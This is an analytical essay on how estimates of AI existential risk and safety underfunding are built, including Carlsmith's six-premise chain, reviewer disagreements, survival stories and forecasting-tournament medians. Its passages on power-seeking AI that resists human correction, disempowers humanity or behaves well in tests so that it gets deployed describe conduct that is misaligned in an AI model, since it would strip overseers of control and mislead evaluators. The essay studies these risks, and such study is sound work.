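# Estimating the gap between AI risk and safety effort, and why expert figures differ by orders of magnitude

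## What an estimate of the gap compares

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster as large as human extinction, and that society does far too little to prevent one. Some of them estimate this gap as a ratio, such as the level of risk divided by the level people would accept, or the right amount of safety spending divided by actual spending. The published estimates differ by factors of thousands and even millions, partly because they are ratios of different quantities.

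Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in Munich that people might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, while some company chiefs acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which is ten million times higher (Koch, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*). In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the columnist Parmy Olson counted 373 full-time safety staff at four leading AI laboratories with more than 11,000 employees between them, a little over 3%. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that, in most of the cases he modelled, it would be worth spending 1% or more of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) to reduce the danger.

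People cite all three numbers to argue that AI is under-regulated or that safety work is underfunded, often as if the numbers measured the same thing.

### Three quantities

Russell's number is a risk gap:

risk gap = estimated risk ÷ acceptable risk

If the estimate is one in ten and the limit is one in 100 million, the estimate is 10,000,000 times the limit (0.1 ÷ 0.00000001). This ratio has no unit because both numbers are probabilities. It is meaningful only if both refer to the same event over the same period.

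Olson's count leads to an effort ratio:

effort ratio = resources spent on making AI more capable ÷ resources spent on making it safe

If everyone at the four companies outside the 373 works on capability, the ratio is about 28 to 1. That is a large assumption, because it counts every lawyer and accountant as a capability researcher. Even a perfect count would not settle whether 28 to 1 is too high.

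Jones's percentage supplies the top half of an effort shortfall:

effort shortfall = safety effort needed ÷ safety effort now

The denominator of the ratio is total present spending. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) divides Jones's optimum for the United States by a worldwide total of just over $100 million for 2024, which gives a ratio of 3,000 to 15,000. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) This result is too low on its own assumptions, because it compares the optimum for one country with spending by the whole world.

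Writers also use "gap" to mean a difference. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a capability-control gap as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither term has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only conceptual. They add that a widening gap would not prove control inadequate, because existing safeguards might still have margin to spare. Nobody can compute this gap today, whereas people do compute the three ratios, well or badly.

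### What links risk to effort

Even if AI is a hundred times too risky, concluding that safety work should grow a hundredfold requires an extra assumption about how much risk a unit of effort removes.

Economists express that assumption as an elasticity, here the percentage by which the risk falls when safety effort rises by 1%. Write it as η, and suppose for simplicity that it stays the same at every level of effort. Then the effort needed to bring the risk down to the acceptable level follows from

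effort shortfall = (risk gap)^(1/η)

If the risk gap is 100, the shortfall is also 100 when η = 1, but it is 10,000 when η = 0.5 and ten billion when η = 0.2. More of the same effort will not close a shortfall that large. Jones offers 0.01 as a plausible lower value for the elasticity and gets around 0.2 in many of the modelled scenarios, but these values come from assumed parameters, not measurements.

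Some of the risk may be impossible to reduce by spending. In Jones's baseline that part is half, so spending alone can never close a risk gap larger than a factor of two. Jones still recommends spending very large sums, up to the point where further spending is no longer worth its cost, regardless of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Society could therefore fill an enormous effort shortfall completely without bringing the risk anywhere near one in 100 million.

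The effort ratio is even further from an estimate of the gap, because it does not appear in the formula. To calculate a shortfall from the ratio of 28 to one, someone has to decide what the ratio should be. If the target were two to one and capability staff did not change, the four laboratories would need about 5,300 safety workers, 14 times the number Olson reported, whereas at a target of 28 to one they would need no more than they have. Any reason for preferring either target would depend on a view of how much risk each safety worker removes and how much each capability researcher adds.

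Authors sometimes introduce the missing assumption with an "if". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety and remarks that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10% and the mathematicians remove a thousandth of it, the figure drops to about 800,000. Both calculations assume that mathematicians can achieve the reduction, which is the hard question.

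### Orders of magnitude

Two figures six orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a million. The number of orders of magnitude in a ratio is its base-ten logarithm, so a factor of ten million is 7 orders, a shortfall by a factor of 3,000 to 15,000 is 3.5 to 4.2, and a factor of 28 is about 1.4.

A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% appear at even intervals rather than crowded together at the left edge, as they would be on an ordinary chart from 0 to 100%. It also turns division into subtraction. Dividing an estimated risk of 10⁻¹ by an acceptable risk of 10⁻⁸ gives a gap of 8 − 1 = 7 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold mistake in either input changes the answer by exactly one order. The formula for the shortfall is simpler too, because the orders of effort needed equal the orders of the risk gap divided by η.

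Orders of magnitude are the natural scale for disagreements about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compares forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The group worried about such a catastrophe put its probability at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a difference of a factor of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. That spread carries over to any estimate of the risk gap, even before anyone specifies what level of risk would be acceptable.

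The scale is misleading for high risks, though. Risks of 50% and 99% differ by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, but the chance of avoiding the disaster is fifty times smaller at 99%.

### Periods and conditions

A cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens at any time within a stated period. An annual risk is the chance that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the annual risk a stays constant for n years, the cumulative probability is

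P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For small risks, the total risk over n years is close to n times the annual risk a. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Ten per cent over ten years is about 1.05% a year, so dividing a ten-year probability by a yearly limit makes the risk gap about ten times too large. The same annual risk over a century would give a total of 65%.

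The assumption that risk is constant may be a poor one for AI. Jones instead treats the danger as a single event at the end of a period of about ten years. In that case, an average annual figure is still useful to compare with a yearly limit, but it does not match the risk in any actual year.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. Paul Christiano, who once headed alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI and has joined the company's board, expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. "If that happens then most people could die," Axios quotes Christiano as saying. The first claim is conditional on people building such a system, and the second on their losing control of it. A forecaster might see a 50% chance that someone builds the system, a 60% chance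 of losing control of it if so, and a 50% chance that most people die if control is lost. The forecaster's unconditional probability of mass death by this route is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. The 60% would look far more alarming if it were quoted without its condition, even though both figures come from the same beliefs.

The assumption people most often leave unstated is how much safety work will be done in the future. A commenter on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about AI, compares the problem to an asteroid. If everyone is sure of deflecting the asteroid, the risk is near zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to work on deflection. Estimating the risk with no human response solves this problem for an asteroid. The commenter argues that this doesn't work for AI, because there is no AI without human activity, and companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary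 course of development. The objection seems right. Estimates are still possible, but an author has to say which level of safety effort they assume: none, today's, or whatever is likely in the future.

### Which disaster

"Doom", "catastrophe" and "existential risk" cover very different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes. Forecasters often prefer a threshold based on the number of deaths, which is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a death threshold, and *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which reports a survey of 272 experts, uses a much lower one.

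| Disaster | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains |
| Irreversible collapse | Humanity permanently loses the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive |
| Permanent disempowerment, or loss of human control | People may live on, even comfortably, but have lost for good any real influence over the course of civilisation |
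| Global catastrophe, by share of deaths | Within five years, over a tenth of the world's initial population dies |
| Catastrophic harm, in the 272-expert survey | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |

These outcomes are not nested. Disempowerment could happen without any deaths, so a question about the death of 10% of the population would miss it. A combined question covers both extinction and disempowerment but doesn't separate them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and a respondent who answered 10% could put the probability of extinction anywhere from 0 to 10%.

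The choice of event changes the estimate even when the forecasters stay the same. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results of a 2022 tournament that covered disasters from every cause. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, a difference of about a factor of three. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, the medians were 9% and 1%, a factor of nine.

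The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show how much estimates for the same event vary with the period and the assumed pace of AI progress. Its panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figure for 2030 is already 1%. This expert could honestly answer a question about "the risk from AI" with either 0.08% or 2%, a 25-fold difference. The looser definition of harm in the 272-expert survey produces far higher figures, up to 21.5% by 2030 for a single category of risk, as Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports.

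If an estimate doesn't specify a period, the probability of human extinction is trivially 100%, because extinction is inevitable sooner or later. The philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as human extinction partly because of this inevitability (Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*).

The outcome and time frame attached to an estimate can easily change when others repeat it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the same 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Either estimate could be divided by an acceptable level of risk to calculate a gap, but the acceptable level would be different for each.

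### The order of work

The dependencies between the quantities settle the order in which to make an estimate.

1. Fix the event, the period and the conditions, including how much safety work the estimate assumes.
2. Estimate the probability of that event.
3. Choose an acceptable probability for the same event over the same period.
4. Divide the estimate by the acceptable level to get the risk gap.
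5. Count present safety effort in people or money, with a stated rule for what qualifies. A count of capability effort under a matching rule gives the effort ratio.
6. Work out the effort needed, from an explicit assumption about how much risk effort removes, and divide by present effort to get the shortfall.
7. Vary each input across the range that informed people defend, and record how many orders of magnitude the result moves.

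## Estimating the probability of catastrophe step by step

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so we can't estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. One alternative is to split the event into steps that all have to happen and multiply their conditional probabilities, as in the earlier example of losing control of superintelligence. The multiplication rule is exact, but it is hard to choose the steps and to estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened.

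The best-known step-by-step estimate for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The paper estimates the probability that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The worry starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any objective. If developers give a capable system the wrong objective, it may have reason to gain power over people and to stop them from correcting it. Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining or keeping power would affect those plans.

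| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
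| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Together, the two 40% figures reduce the product by a factor of six, and the other four premises reduce it by a factor of three. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any input. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and can limit its abilities, monitor it, and test it before release. Carlsmith finds it much harder to judge whether even this is difficult compared with building a dangerous system that looks good enough to deploy.

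Failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage might not escalate to human disempowerment. That is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and disasters of that size would probably provoke recalls, laws and international agreements. On the other hand, a world that has already let things go so far wrong may not recover well.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new factors. Greater confidence that APS systems will be feasible can't explain the whole change, because setting that factor to 100% gives only 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have raised a later factor or assigned more probability to catastrophes that don't require all of the premises. In the original report, Carlsmith suggested adding only a percentage point or two for those catastrophes.

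### How small changes compound

The next table moves all six factors by the same number of percentage points, with a ceiling of 99%.

| Premise | −20 points | −10 points | Carlsmith | +10 points | +20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Incentives | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Alignment difficulty | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| High-impact failures | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
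| Disempowerment | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 85% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| **Product** | **0.36%** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.5%** | **25%** |

People can reach very different estimates without holding an eccentric view on any single premise. Someone 20 percentage points more sceptical than Carlsmith at every step gets 0.36%, while someone 20 points more worried gets 25%, a factor of 70. With 30 points in each direction, the estimates range from 0.04% to 43%, or three orders of magnitude.

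Because no factor can exceed 100%, the 5.1% product can rise less than 20-fold, but it can fall arbitrarily close to zero. A change of a given size also affects the product more when the factor is low. Cutting a 40% factor by ten percentage points reduces the product by a quarter, while the same cut to a 95% factor reduces it by about a tenth.

Carlsmith ran a similar test with low-end and high-end values for the premises and got a range of about 1% to 40%. Even Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations stood out that day.

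### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and twelve of them gave probabilities for the chain of steps or something close to it. They include the philosopher David Thorstad; the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for predicting that advanced AI would arrive soon; and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

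| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | at least 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
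| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
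| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The twelve totals range from 0.00002% to at least 77%, a factor of nearly four million. But the middle two are 3.5% and 2%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo both estimated all six factors, so we can see where they disagree. Their overall probabilities differ by 6.3 orders of magnitude. Alignment difficulty contributes 2.9 of these and disempowerment 2.3. Incentives and high-impact failures together add 1.1, and feasibility and catastrophe add almost nothing. Similarly, Soares and Thorstad both think APS systems will probably be feasible by 2070, and nearly all their disagreement is about what happens afterwards. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's 40% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment and changed nothing else, the overall probability would rise from 0.00002% to 0.7%.

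The less extreme reviewers disagree in more scattered ways, sometimes even when their totals match. Wallace and the anonymous engineer, for example, both arrive at 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 but expects them to do great damage if they are built and the earlier premises hold. The engineer thinks they are very likely but expects people to prevent the damage. The two would react in opposite ways to news that someone had built such a system, and they would probably recommend different work today.

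Thorstad has since published a fuller case against the alignment-difficulty and power-seeking steps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad accepts that power would help an agent reach many different goals, but argues that the agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. An agent that seeks some power may also stop far short of disempowering humanity. So the argument for catastrophe requires AI systems with badly wrong values, not just imperfect ones. For example, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

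Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that AI systems will have badly wrong values. Much of it comes from simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Systems with broad training should make fewer such mistakes. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

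The logical part of this case is strong, because "useful for many goals" is a much weaker claim than "likely to end in human disempowerment". The GPT-4o exchange is weaker evidence. It shows that a model can recognise the right answer to a hypothetical question, but one of Carlsmith's routes to disaster involves systems that behave well in tests because they benefit from deployment. An incomplete case for a premise is a reason not to accept it, but putting the premise at 0.1% requires positive grounds for thinking that alignment will be easy. Thorstad's remarks about broad training seem too slight to support odds of 999 to 1 against it.

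Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers the figure much too low. Soares expects society to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it were not very hard. Soares also thinks that few systems will be capable enough to do enormous damage and still weak enough for people to correct, which leaves little room for useful warnings. Someone who judges the premises one by one can therefore easily miss that a single belief about society's competence raises several factors at once.

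### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, has argued that estimates built from a long chain of steps tend to be too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives a 1.6% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

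The objection has three parts. The main one, which Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that forecasters multiply absolute probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have happened.

Multiplying the separate failure probabilities of several safeguards can greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a competent world, each of four safeguards independently fails with a probability of 10%, and in an incompetent world, each fails with a probability of 90%. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying four of these gives 6.25%. The correct probability that all four fail is 33%, about five times as high. Once the first safeguard has failed, the world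 is probably the incompetent kind, so the later factors should be 82%, 89% and 90%. Few people who started at 50% would think to raise their later estimates that far.

Another part of the objection is that an author can lower the result just by dividing the same story into more stages. Many people are reluctant to give any uncertain claim a probability above, say, 80%. If each stage gets 80%, the final probability is 26% with six stages, 7% with twelve and about 1% with twenty.

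Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system even though it isn't attractive, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe.

A chain can include extra routes if it branches. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that transformative AI (able to do every economically valuable task better than people) arrives (p₁), that it takes over key decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, it cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later:

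p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With every probability set at 50%, the total is about 19%. Leaving out the delayed route would reduce it to 12.5%. Growiec and Prettner also choose their own illustrative values to roughly reproduce the published estimates of well-known people, from Yann LeCun's under 0.01% to Yudkowsky's over 95%. Because the formula can fit almost any opinion, its agreement with the published totals is not evidence for the formula or for the opinions.

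Defenders of multi-step estimates can rightly reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem. If the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right however many steps there are. Carlsmith points out that a short argument has the opposite defect, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in multi-step estimates doesn't mean that guessing the total directly would be better.

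Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (35%), and deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This match is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith was used to the six-premise version and deliberately made the numbers consistent, so we can't tell what someone starting from three premises would have said.

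The fallacy is best understood as a list of ways to get the factors wrong. It is a reason to raise an estimate only if someone shows that a particular factor was estimated without taking the earlier premises into account, or that a particular route to catastrophe is missing. For example, Kokotajlo's six factors multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo gave a total of 65%. Using the higher figure requires an explanation for the other 21 percentage points.

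### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. Instead of asking what has to go wrong, the three philosophers list the ways humanity could survive and calculate the chance that none of them works. There are four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
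- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Each story has its own obstacle. AI is attracting large amounts of money and talent, and even millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous. A ban requires agreement among rivals who all stand to gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight must become more reliable as systems become more powerful.

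The probability of destruction is the product of the four stories' chances of failing, each conditional on the earlier stories having failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it for several imaginary forecasters.

| Chance that the story succeeds, if those above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
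| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The table is correct, but the discussion around it has two slips. A forecaster who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% should get a probability of destruction between 32% and 81%, but the paper has 24% for the lower end, which is the result for five stories instead of four. The paper also claims that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but the two chances are 99.99% and 34%, a factor of about three. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's.

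Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. Anyone who puts the risk below 5% must then believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time in the remaining cases. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75% is unreasonably confident depends on how serious the obstacles are, which Cappelen and colleagues argue about but don't measure.

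The result also depends on the period, which is a few thousand years. A ban or a system of oversight would have to be extraordinarily durable to last that long. For oversight to have a 90% chance of lasting even a thousand years, the annual probability of failure can't be much above one in 9,500. The long period makes the strong optimist's column hard to defend, but it also makes these totals a poor comparison for Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. The two estimates also cover different events. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom, which Carlsmith's disempowerment premise could include.

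The authors acknowledge that their list of stories might be incomplete. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve every total in the table. This is the multiple-stage problem again, since destruction still requires everything to fail, so each extra layer lowers the estimate. The moderate optimist's column looks especially doubtful because staying at 50% throughout assumes that three failures in a row are no evidence about the fourth. In the example of the competent and incompetent worlds, the chance that the next safeguard works falls from 50% to 18%, 11% and then 10% as earlier ones fail.

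An even larger assumption is that one success is enough. Soares objects that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If humanity needs four successes, each with a 50% chance given that the earlier ones happened, its chance of survival is 6.25% and the risk is 93.75%. If any one success is enough, and each has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 6.25%. Neither structure is right for every step. A permanent technical plateau would be enough by itself, but alignment is enough only if it holds for every extremely powerful system that anyone builds, which requires many successes.

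### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to make such calculations before they release superintelligent systems. Under his proposal, reported in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), each company would work out a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He hopes that if several companies agreed on the figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules. He puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. The research behind the proposal, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), uses games between AI models to estimate how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.

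The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists wondered whether the explosion could set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. The Guardian reports that Compton approved the first test after calculating the odds of such a reaction to be slightly less than one in three million, and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the same figure.

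That figure appears to be a misreading. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, which says that Compton would not go ahead if the chances were more than about "three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Nautilus also reads Buck's article this way. Compton's limit of three in a million is one in 333,000, nine times the probability in the newspaper version.

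The three-in-a-million figure may never have been a real probability estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, flatly denied it in the 1970s and wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists supports him. They compared the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. This gave a safety margin based on known physics. The physics or the calculation could still have been wrong, but nobody seems to have estimated the chance of that.

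No comparable theory exists for AI. A company calculating its Compton constant today would have to rely heavily on judgement, probably in a chain much like Carlsmith's. The result would probably vary widely depending on who made the judgements, as the reviewers' figures did. Multiplying the probabilities for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment gives a rough probability of losing control, given that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's original factors give 10%, Kokotajlo's give 64%, and Thorstad's give 1.5 in a million, which is half of Compton's supposed limit. A company could publish any of these figures without making an arithmetical error, so its estimate would be of little use unless outsiders set the definitions and could challenge each factor.

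## How far experts' probabilities differ

The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's draft gave probabilities that differed by a factor of nearly four million, but Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and all of them were responding to one person's argument. Asking many people the same precisely worded question measures disagreement better. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

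The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both while working in teams over four stages.

The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the best predictors scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows if the same is true of forecasts for 2100.

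Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from AI. Extinction includes the world's population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
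| **Experts ÷ superforecasters** | **200** | **37** | **8** |
| AI catastrophe: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Experts ÷ superforecasters** | **35** | **7** | **6** |

Using the experts' figure for extinction instead of the superforecasters' makes the risk gap 200 times larger if the period ends in 2030, but only eight times larger if it ends in 2100. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2050 is 8% of their median for 2100, so they placed almost all of the risk in the second half of the century. The experts' median for 2050 is 37% of their median for 2100.

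Participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts by this measure, the reciprocal score, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are better forecasts. The top fifth is only five people, and superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting one another. As Hadshar points out, they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

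### Individual answers on a logarithmic scale

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Half of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or less, but even those low estimates differ widely on a logarithmic scale. The highest superforecaster estimate is 100 billion times (eleven orders of magnitude) the lowest one above zero.

Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 are spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, a range of about three orders of magnitude. The same experts' answers for extinction by 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude.

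Some participants answered exactly 0%. Zero has no logarithm, so anyone plotting the answers on a logarithmic scale has to leave these out or assign them an arbitrary position, such as one in a quadrillion. Participants who wrote 0% may have thought extinction by AI was impossible, or may have rounded down. Leaving the zeros out understates the spread, but taking them literally makes the ratio between the highest and lowest answers infinite.

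The figure of eleven orders of magnitude depends on two people, so one careless answer could account for much of it. Participants in the tournament later recalled careless answers, including a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live and others that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But even without the most extreme answers, the superforecasters differed by more than four orders of magnitude. At least a tenth of them went below 0.00002%, Thorstad's figure for 2070, while half went above 0.38%.

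Differences between very small probabilities may not mean much. If a forecaster often says 75%, we can check whether about three-quarters of those events happen. To check forecasts of one in a million in the same way, we would need about a million of them. Nobody has a track record of telling one in a million from one in a billion. In a side experiment with members of the public, changing the wording and answer format moved the median estimate by six orders of magnitude.

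This probably helps explain why the spread is widest for near dates. Nearly everyone thinks extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, so most answers fall in the range where people have the least basis for choosing a number. Estimates for later dates are higher, and high estimates can't be many orders of magnitude apart because no probability can exceed 100%. The gap between 0.1% and 30% by 2100 is smaller on a logarithmic scale than the gap for 2030, but much more likely to reflect different beliefs about the world.

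### Debate

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament* says the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, so that together they would converge on good forecasts. If the two groups had disagreed because they had heard different arguments, discussion should have brought them closer together.

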